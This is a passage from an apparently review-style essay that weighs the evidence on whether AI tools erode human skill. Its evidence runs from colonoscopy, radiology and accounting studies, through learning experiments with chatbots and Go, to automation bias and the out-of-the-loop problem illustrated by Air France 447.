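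This was the first clinical evidence that experienced doctors might get worse at their unaided work after using AI, and it drew many objections. The most serious is that the patients in the later period were different. They were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. More of them were also men, who have more adenomas than women. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, but for age they only divided patients into those under and over 60. They also did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary by a Stanford gastroenterologist, concludes that differences between the groups probably remain after the adjustment.

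The mix of patients may have changed because Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme mid-study, on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload had tired the doctors or left them less time. But the doctors' total workload may have risen less than this, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and many of the extra ones presumably filled slots that screening had occupied. The patients from the waiting lists could still have had fewer adenomas to find.

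Another of the study's results strengthens this doubt. When the doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still fewer than the 28.4% they had found unaided before AI was introduced. If the doctors had simply become worse at searching, AI should have made up for some of the decline, though they may have declined by more than it could offset. But a change in the patients could also explain the result, because it would lower the detection rates both with and without AI.

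The study had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. A doctor who rushes this step sees less. If the doctors had started to hurry on days without AI, their detection rate would have fallen without any loss of ability, and they could have restored it immediately by slowing down.

Critics also point to the study's secondary outcomes. The number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Margondai and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The first result is weaker evidence against skill loss than it sounds, because the fall was 20%, about the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. It missed significance because the counts vary so much from patient to patient.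 Advanced adenomas were so rare that a rise or fall of nearly half could have gone undetected. The doctors may have missed more small growths while finding the dangerous ones as often as before, but the numbers are too small to confirm this.

Even if the fall was real, disuse is an unlikely cause. In the roughly three months after AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill so quickly, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues mostly describe a change in effort, in which doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marker may keep waiting when the AI is off. Patients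 would be worse off either way, but a doctor can correct a bad habit much faster than relearn a lost skill.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the same journal, propose that doctors shift their attention when a tool reliably does part of the work. They might spend less effort scanning for growths and more on exposing the whole lining. The letter treats the Polish results as proof that this is already happening, but the study did not measure what the doctors were attending to. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the work hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

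They also raise the possibility that randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy exaggerate its benefit. These trials compare aided examinations with unaided ones, often by the same doctors, and using AI may have made those doctors worse at working without it. Zhou replies that nobody can judge this without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the unaided group had been using AI.

### Colonoscopy in Norway and Japan

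*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three successive phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven were still building experience. The next section covers what trainees gain or lose.

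The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds ratio between the first phase and the last was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. Three of the six doctors did better at the end than at the start, and three did worse. The reasons for the examinations also shifted slightly between the phases, which by a rough calculation could account for about half of the 1.1-percentage-point fall.

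The trial is good evidence against a large and lasting loss, but it cannot rule out a moderate one. Pedersen and colleagues chose its size to detect a five-point rise in each group while the AI was in use, the gain they expected from earlier studies of such systems. The lower end of the interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The two studies' results also conflict less than their conclusions do. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that a gap this wide between the odds ratios would occur about one time in thirteen even if AI had the same effect in both countries.

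The Norwegian measure may also have missed the kind of decline that Budzyń and colleagues saw. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian trial counted polyps of all types, but only those that the doctor judged by eye to be at least 5 mm across. If AI makes doctors less careful about very small growths, only the Polish measure would show it. Such a decline would matter less to patients, because the smallest growths rarely turn into cancer. Pedersen and colleagues admit that their measure is a less well-tested indicator of quality, and doctors differ considerably in how they estimate polyp size.

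Pedersen and colleagues put more weight on the timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the study measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. They suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the average examination in the last phase came about four months after the average one in the AI phase. A doctor could have lost a bad habit within the first dozen patients of the last phase, too early for it to have much effect on the average for the whole phase. Such a fast recovery would fit experiments in which people quickly relearned other skills.

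A Japanese study complicates that explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one hospital for three years, with AI in half the examination rooms. Like the Polish doctors, they kept switching between aided and unaided work, but their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced improved at unaided detection, while those who had started below 25% stayed about the same. According to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors, far more than the other two studies. It analysed 4,712 examinations, half of them unaided.

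| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced group | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 53 |
| Unaided examinations | 795 before AI, 648 after its introduction | 1,075 before AI, 1,045 after its removal | 2,356 over three years |
| Measure | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one adenoma |
| AI use at the time of the unaided work | On other days | None | In other rooms |
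| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% before, 27.2% after | No decline |

The Japanese result also has problems. Over three years, doctors may improve for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) welcomes the findings but notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. The study matched patients examined with and without AI on recorded characteristics, but Henry and East, in the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), noticed that, oddly, doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts as 31 without AI and 16 with it.

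Henry and East suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues reply that the cancers averaged about 20 mm across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the patients probably differed in some way the study had not recorded. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the rest of the study less reassuring, because if the matching left the two groups with different numbers of cancers, unrecorded differences between patients could also have affected the unaided detection rate.

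### Experts who never relied on the aid

The experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it, and they may have ignored it. Pedersen and colleagues report that some doctors found the AI's sound signal disturbing, and suggest that experts may be less enthusiastic about software meant to improve them. A doctor who ignores the AI's marker keeps searching as before and gets just as much practice, so taking the AI away would not affect their performance. If that is what happened, the trial shows that experts can work beside a tool without harm, but not what happens to experts who depend on one.

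The doctors' score could have stayed the same even if they relied on the AI, because the AI could have caught what they missed when they searched less carefully. But then their detection should have dropped, at least for a while, when the AI was removed, and it barely changed. Either these experts never relied on the AI or they recovered quickly. Data on where they looked during each phase could show which.

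It is also uncertain how much the Polish doctors gained from AI. In the months after it arrived, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with it and 22.4% without it, a gap small enough to be chance. Experts who clearly do better with a machine and use it for years would provide the best evidence on the atrophy claim. Most of the doctors in these studies do not fit that description. The Japanese doctors come closest, since their detection improved with AI over three years.

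### Radiologists

Radiologists are a better group to test, because AI has clearly helped some of them and can take over a large part of their work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish breast screening trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard method, and the reading workload fell by 44%. If those radiologists read far fewer scans for years, their unaided skill might fade. The trial's main results cover detection, workload and the cancers that appeared between screenings, but not how well the same radiologists now read without AI.

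Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 for, among other things, studies of unaided performance after exposure to AI. Of the nine main studies in the review, only the Polish colonoscopy study measured retained skill. The search was not exhaustive, and the nine studies leave out the Norwegian and Japanese colonoscopy research, so it may also have missed work in radiology. The mammography experiments in the review tested how readers respond when the AI suggests a wrong answer or overlooks a cancer. The readers' accuracy fell sharply, which is evidence of automation bias rather than lost skill.

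### An accounting firm after its software went away

Office workers seldom have a measure of skill like the adenoma detection rate, so a loss of skill can go unnoticed for longer. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to handle its clients' fixed assets, such as equipment that loses value over time. When the firm withdrew the software, its staff found they had lost skills that had once been routine. Neither they nor their managers had fully recognised the loss while the software was working.

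The accountants' case is closer to the atrophy claim than the colonoscopy studies are. The Polish doctors still did about half of their examinations unaided, while the accountants had left a mental task to the machine for years, much like the pilots who had stopped navigating by radio beacon. The accountants' and pilots' cases suggest that experts are most at risk of losing a skill when a machine takes over an entire mental task and their job no longer gives them a reason to do it themselves.

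The accounting study is a history of one firm, with no test scores from before the software arrived and no comparison with accountants who kept doing the work by hand. It shows that skill can disappear unnoticed from a working office, but not how often this happens or how long it takes. Newer staff may never have done the calculations by hand, so the study also cannot clearly separate skill decay from never-skilling.

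## Learning a skill with AI at hand

Any accountants at that firm who never did the calculations by hand have no old skill to relearn. Never-skilling is also easier to overlook than skill decay. Researchers could compare the Polish doctors' detection rates with their rates from before AI, but a trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier record, and their AI-assisted work may look as good as an expert's.

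To measure never-skilling, researchers have to compare people who learn with AI to people who learn without it, and test both groups without it. Several teams have now done this with generative AI, assigning learners to the groups at random, which the colonoscopy studies did not do.

### A new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Trio lets a program do several things at once, and the first task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half the programmers could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the full solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as they could, then took a quiz without AI.

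Programmers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. A gap of this size would put the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the group without AI. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The group without AI learned more even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with AI completed.

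The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether a person can find and explain a fault in code, and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they have a plausible explanation. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, while both groups had code to read. Reviewers also need debugging skills when AI-written code is wrong.

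Of the 52 participants, 29 had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, which supported the research, describes the group as mostly junior. Participants without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Even senior programmers are beginners with a new tool, so a whole team can fail to learn the library its product depends on.

From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

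| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
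| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything to it, and scored 26 points higher on the quiz. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. Curious or able programmers may be more likely both to ask about concepts and to do well on a quiz. Those who asked only about concepts did no better than people without AI, so using it this way seems to have preserved learning without adding to it.

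The quiz came minutes after the tasks and covered a single library. It shows that the AI users learned less about Trio that day, but not whether they would catch up after a month of using it. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, where users ask fewer questions, but did not test one.

### School mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, held over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without notes or laptops, on problems very similar to the practice ones.

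During practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes, others had a plain chatbot running GPT-4, and a third set had a tutor version of the same model. Teachers supplied correct solutions and common mistakes for every problem to the tutor version, and the researchers instructed it to give hints without revealing the answer. The table shows average marks out of 100, calculated from the results in the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

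| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor version | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. A rough calculation from the published error suggests the true drop in exam marks was between 3% and 30%.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch". The message they sent most often was "What is the answer?" The chatbot's mistakes could have caused the loss instead, since it answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but then students should have done worst on the exam problems whose practice versions it most often got wrong. Its reasoning errors, by far the most common kind, sharply lowered practice marks but made little difference in the exam. A current model would rarely get such problems wrong, so it would mislead fewer students, but copying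 from it would also give them the right answer more often.

The tutor version more than doubled practice marks, but its users did no better in the exam than students without AI. Its safeguards seem to have prevented harm without adding any learning measurable in the exam. The tutor had both the correct solutions and an instruction to give hints, so the trial can't fully separate their effects, though the analysis of the chatbot's errors suggests that the hints mattered more.

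The students misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor believed they had done significantly better in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have made the same mistake.

### Lost effort and lost skill

People who have just had an assistant may also do worse without it because they stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recorded how often people gave up. In three online experiments, people worked on fractions or reading comprehension, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem's solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get it. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Participants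 could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

| | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI | Answered wrongly: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 23% / 15% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 19% / 16% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 16% / 10% |

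(The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%.)

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people who could not do fractions could avoid exclusion by copying answers from the AI. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. The second experiment screened people with an unaided test at the start. The gap in problems solved was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

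In each experiment, skipped problems account for about half of the gap and wrong answers for the rest. Either could reflect less effort or less skill, since people may skip a problem because they can't do it, or get one wrong because they hurried. A whole session lasted only about fifteen minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget how to add fractions. The people without AI had just worked through a series of problems themselves and seen the correct solution after each mistake, so they were probably better practised for the test. Some of the people with AI may have been annoyed to lose it. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which would make unaided work feel harder. They did not test that explanation, and since the final problems came straight after the AI was removed, the effect might be gone by the next day.

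In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the people who never had AI. All these groups had done about equally well on the opening test, which makes a difference in ability a less likely explanation, but that test had only three easy problems. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI available to them solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group without AI. Both groups had worked unaided, so the people who chose to do so were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, which suggests that the opening test missed some differences.

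### What an assisted score predicts

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, published in September 2026 by Wu, Belem and colleagues, allows two comparisons, one between randomly assigned groups and one between people who did and did not use AI. In the experiment, 124 people solved puzzles in which five clues fix the order of six objects. They first worked alone for about eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could ask for help, and then everyone worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other, out of the one point that a solved puzzle earned.

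The comparison between the randomly assigned groups gives weak evidence of harm. Between the first phase and the last, people without AI sped up by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. That is the order one would expect if help displaces learning. But the difference between cheap help and none passed only a lenient significance test, which chance alone would pass up to one time in ten. All three groups were equally accurate at the end, but people who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds a puzzle, against 92 for those without AI.

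The other comparison looks worse for AI but is weaker evidence. In the last phase, people who had asked for help at least once placed 3.42 objects a minute, and people who had never asked placed 3.86. Those who asked may have been the ones who found the puzzles hard. Wu and colleagues also found that people who worked longer on their own before asking gained more skill, but this correlation was fairly weak and doesn't show that waiting caused the gain. The number of requests was unrelated to skill gain.

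Wu and colleagues' most useful result for employers comes from using everyone's speed in the middle phase to predict their speed in the last one. The prediction was too high by 0.22 objects a minute on average for people who had used AI, and too low by 0.15 for everyone else. An assisted score reflects both the person's skill and the machine's help. If two people both place four objects a minute, one alone and the other with hints, the second will probably be slower than the first once the hints stop.

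An error of 0.22 is only about 6% of the AI users' final speed, but this assistant revealed only one position at a time and charged for it. In the Turkish classrooms, where help was free, students with the tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as students without AI, but no higher in the exam. A company that judges recruits by the work they produce with AI may overrate them in the same way, and it usually gives no exam that would reveal the mistake.

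### Go players and trainee endoscopists

Professional players of the board game Go improved after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated a human world champion in March 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) graded more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they compared the player's chance of winning with the chance if the player had made the move chosen by another superhuman program. The quality of human moves had stayed comparatively flat for 66 years and rose substantially after AlphaGo's victory.

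The players seem to have understood something about why the machine's moves worked, rather than only memorising them. Shin and colleagues looked at moves where memory would not help. About 60% of human moves differed from the program's choice, and those improved too. So did moves made after the first twenty, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also responded better just after an opponent had departed from the program's line.

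A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in the game, but it helps to compare players who happened to have access to the new programs with those who didn't. *Computers and chess masters*, an article on AI and elite performance, reports that players in the Korean army who could not use the programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also reports that Choi and colleagues found that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

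Trainee doctors may have benefited as well. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six new endoscopists at one Polish centre, three who had trained with software that marks suspicious spots on the screen and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and sessile lesions, which have no stalk, in 12.5%, compared with 7.1%.

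The trainees were no worse without the software, which suggests that it had not been doing their looking for them. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that its alerts worked as feedback. The software also raised many false alarms, so the trainees had to check each marked spot themselves, which may have taught them to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. They took about a minute longer over each inspection, although inspection times were missing for 38% of patients.

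This is much weaker evidence than the number of patients suggests. Nobody assigned the doctors to their training at random, and their mentors may have differed. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so one or two talented people among the three could explain the whole gap. The study's margin of error, 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points, is based on the 6,000 patients and doesn't account for there being only six doctors.

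### Who does the thinking

The programmers and students who learned least could get finished answers from their assistant. Many did, and so missed the attempts and mistakes they would have learned from. A Go professional studies with a program but has to choose every move in a match alone. The trainee endoscopists' software came closer to doing the task for them, since spotting growths is the skill they were there to learn. But it only pointed to possible growths, and the trainees still had to decide what they were looking at. Wu and colleagues cite a similar result from a chess study by Poulidis and others, in which the effect of AI help depended on whether it prescribed a move or only directed the player's attention.

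To improve learning, an AI may need to give learners information they would otherwise lack, as well as leave the thinking to them. The Turkish tutor left the thinking to its users, but they only matched students who had a teacher and a textbook. Professionals could learn things from the Go programs that no human teacher knew. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes how open-source versions also show the program's rating of each move and let players explore other positions. Similarly, an alert over a growth that the trainee has just overlooked gives the trainee new information.

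Newer trials of AI tutors also suggest that feedback on mistakes matters. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found that AI help during mathematics practice made students more likely to get the next attempt right after an error. Gains on a later test were only marginally significant, and appeared when the AI was part of a programme that required students to get three answers right in a row.

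This explanation fits the results, but the two sets of studies differ in other ways. The evidence of harm comes from randomised experiments that lasted between 15 minutes and four school sessions, and most of the participants were earning a small fee online. The Go and endoscopy results come from records of people who trained for months or years and whose careers depended on the skill. No study here randomly assigned trainees in a profession to an AI that gives answers or one that only points things out, and then tested them a year later.

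Ordinary office work has more in common with the experiments, because employers mostly reward finished output. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported reading less documentation when they work with AI, and learning fewer programming languages or learning them more superficially. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI tends to be shallower, and one expected never to be "as good at programming as someone who grew up without artificial intelligence". These are impressions, which can be very wrong, as the Turkish students' were, although the students overestimated how much they had learned.

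## Why people miss a machine's errors or take over too late

People who have kept their skills can still fail to correct a machine. Suppose an automated pump starts giving a hospital patient too much painkiller. The nurse has to notice that something is wrong, understand that the pump is the cause, decide to overrule it, and act before the patient is harmed. Lost skill, lost situation awareness, or deference to the machine can make the nurse fail at any of these steps.

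| Step | Lost skill | Lost situation awareness | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | No longer recognises the early signs of an overdose | Has just started the shift and doesn't know how the patient was an hour ago | Doesn't check the patient because the pump's alarm is silent |
| Understand | Has forgotten how quickly the drug builds up | Doesn't know that a colleague changed the pump's settings | Believes the pump's display over the patient's symptoms |
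| Decide | Can no longer work out a safe dose, so leaves the pump alone | Thinks there is more time than there is | Assumes the pump has a reason for the dose |
| Act in time | Fumbles with a drip that they used to set by hand | Has to find out how much of the drug the patient has already had | Waits for the pump to correct itself |

Only the lost-skill column describes atrophy. A nurse with every necessary skill can still fail at all four steps for the other reasons, so a missed error or a late takeover does not by itself show that skill has faded. Showing that requires testing the nurse with the pump off and comparing the result with an earlier one.

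*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, points out that intervening takes both the understanding to see that action is needed and the control to carry it out. A nurse who sees that a pump must be stopped, for example, still needs a stop button. The framework also separates handover, in which a person takes over from a failing system, from error detection, in which a person judges the system's output and decides whether to override it. Most of the evidence on handover comes from cockpits and laboratory simulations, while some of the best recent evidence on error detection comes from medicine.

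### Taking over from a machine

Psychologists call the difficulty of resuming an automated task the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, and then made the program fail. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with low situation awareness. They listed lost skill as a possible cause of the problem in general, but thought people in their experiment had most likely lost awareness because they had switched from doing the task to watching it. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept.

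In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of four tasks (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) or did them with less human input. For example, hospital software that recommends a treatment is more automated than software that only flags abnormal symptoms. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if an outcome always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls.

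| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

People performed better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it failed. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The trade-off in performance looked much steeper when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action, where the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The published correlations suggest that this figure rests on only two experiments, so it is not a strong reason to leave the choice of action to people.

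In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students who had only just learned the tasks. They had no established skill to lose, so their trouble after a breakdown is poor evidence of skill decay. Some may have learned the task less well because the machine did much of it during practice, but that would be never-skilling rather than skill decay. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. Their doubt is reasonable, since a student doing a simulated control task faces far fewer interacting faults than a crew in a real cockpit.

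### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest. The copilot at the controls had 2,936 flying hours and the other had 6,547. The times in the table come from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

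| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic throttle. The pilot at the controls takes over and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:10 | A stall warning sounds for three seconds |
| 2:10:16 | The other pilot says they have lost the speed readings, and soon afterwards asks the first several times to descend |
| 2:10:36 | The speed display on the left recovers |
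| 2:10:51 | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot at the controls sets full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agree again. The aircraft is close to its highest point, about 38,000 feet |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the warning stops |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

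Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. No airspeed display was wrong for more than 61 seconds. By the time the last one recovered, the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose.

The pilot took the controls within seconds of the alarm that signalled the autopilot had disconnected. The harm came from the first inputs, which were large and put the aircraft into a steep climb that used up its speed. BEA attributed their size to surprise, a lack of practical training in flying by hand at high altitude, and controls that responded differently from usual after the fault.

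*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots launch from a carrier. The manual requires them to keep their hands off the stick during the catapult launch, because correcting the computer by hand makes a crash more likely. They still watch the launch closely and remain responsible for it.

The crew of flight 447 also failed to understand what was happening. Both copilots knew within about ten seconds that they had lost the speed readings, but neither called for the procedure for that fault. Neither ever mentioned the stall warning or the shaking that came with it.

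The cockpit gave the pilots misleading and incomplete information. No message showed that the speed measurements disagreed. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning. The flight director's steering cues disappeared and reappeared several times, and when the long warning began, they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose slightly. Later, the stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings. Lowering the nose could bring the warning back, and at least twice the pilot seems to have responded by pulling up again, which silenced it.

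BEA investigators compared the accident with other flights on which crews had lost their speed readings. Almost all the crews that heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, and none carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. This is strong evidence that the signals and the training would have confused other crews too. However, apparently none of those earlier flights seriously departed from its planned path, so confusing signals do not fully explain the steep climb.

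The pilots' training records weaken the case for skill decay. Both copilots had practised a loss of airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. But the exercise produced none of the messages that appeared on the night, and they had never practised the procedure in the air at high altitude. They had met stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at low altitude, where they knew the warning was coming. Nobody had taught them to handle a sudden stall at 38,000 feet, so they could hardly have lost that skill.

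An internal Air France review provides the best evidence of skill loss. It found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly and that pilots had lost "good sense and general aeronautical knowledge". BEA also warned that training gave pilots too little chance to learn or keep basic flying skills. But the investigators had no earlier measure of how well these two pilots flew by hand, so nobody can tell whether they had become worse. The accident is better evidence that automation can keep pilots from learning some skills than that it made them lose skills they once had.

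The pilot at the controls may also have deferred to the automation. The pilot seems to have followed the flight director and may have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which is true only while its normal protections are working. BEA inferred this from the pilot's inputs and words but could not confirm it.

The captain's return is a clearer example of lost situation awareness. The captain, the most experienced of the three with nearly 11,000 flying hours, came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had not seen the plane climb. By then the plane was close to its height at the start of the break, several warnings were going on and off, and the copilots could say only that they had lost control and tried everything. Even a pilot with intact skills would have struggled to work out in time what had gone wrong.

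### Checking a machine's answers

Automation bias can mislead people who check a machine's answers even when they have plenty of time and no aircraft to control. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on both automation bias and complacency, or poor monitoring of a machine. Researchers had usually studied the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey explained both by how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. For example, a nurse with six patients, however skilled, may neglect one patient's pump because the other five need help.

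In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues measured how incorrect advice affects radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale. They believed a new AI system was suggesting a rating for each one, but the researchers had written the suggestions. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

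| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though still less than half the time. Part of the gap between the two columns exists because right suggestions helped, so the gap overstates how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy below its unaided level. A system in clinical use would also make far fewer errors than this one, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

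The radiologists had not worked with this system for years, so their errors show that deference can begin on the first day. But experience gave some protection, which suggests that skill and deference are linked. If radiologists lose skill, they may find it harder to tell when to reject a suggestion, and so defer more. The experiment did not test this, and experienced radiologists may differ from beginners in confidence as well as skill.

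Another study that Sánchez reviews comes closer to separating deference from lost skill, because the same people read the same images with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They could find many of these cancers unaided, so they had not lost the skill to see them. The study was small and deliberately included many cases on which the AI was wrong, so the size of the drop in ordinary screening could be quite different.

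Knowing about AI's weaknesses doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. In a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, one group could consult ordinary suggestions from a language model. The other group's suggestions contained serious errors in three of six written cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group. The course may therefore have made the physicians harder to mislead, even though it didn't fully protect them.

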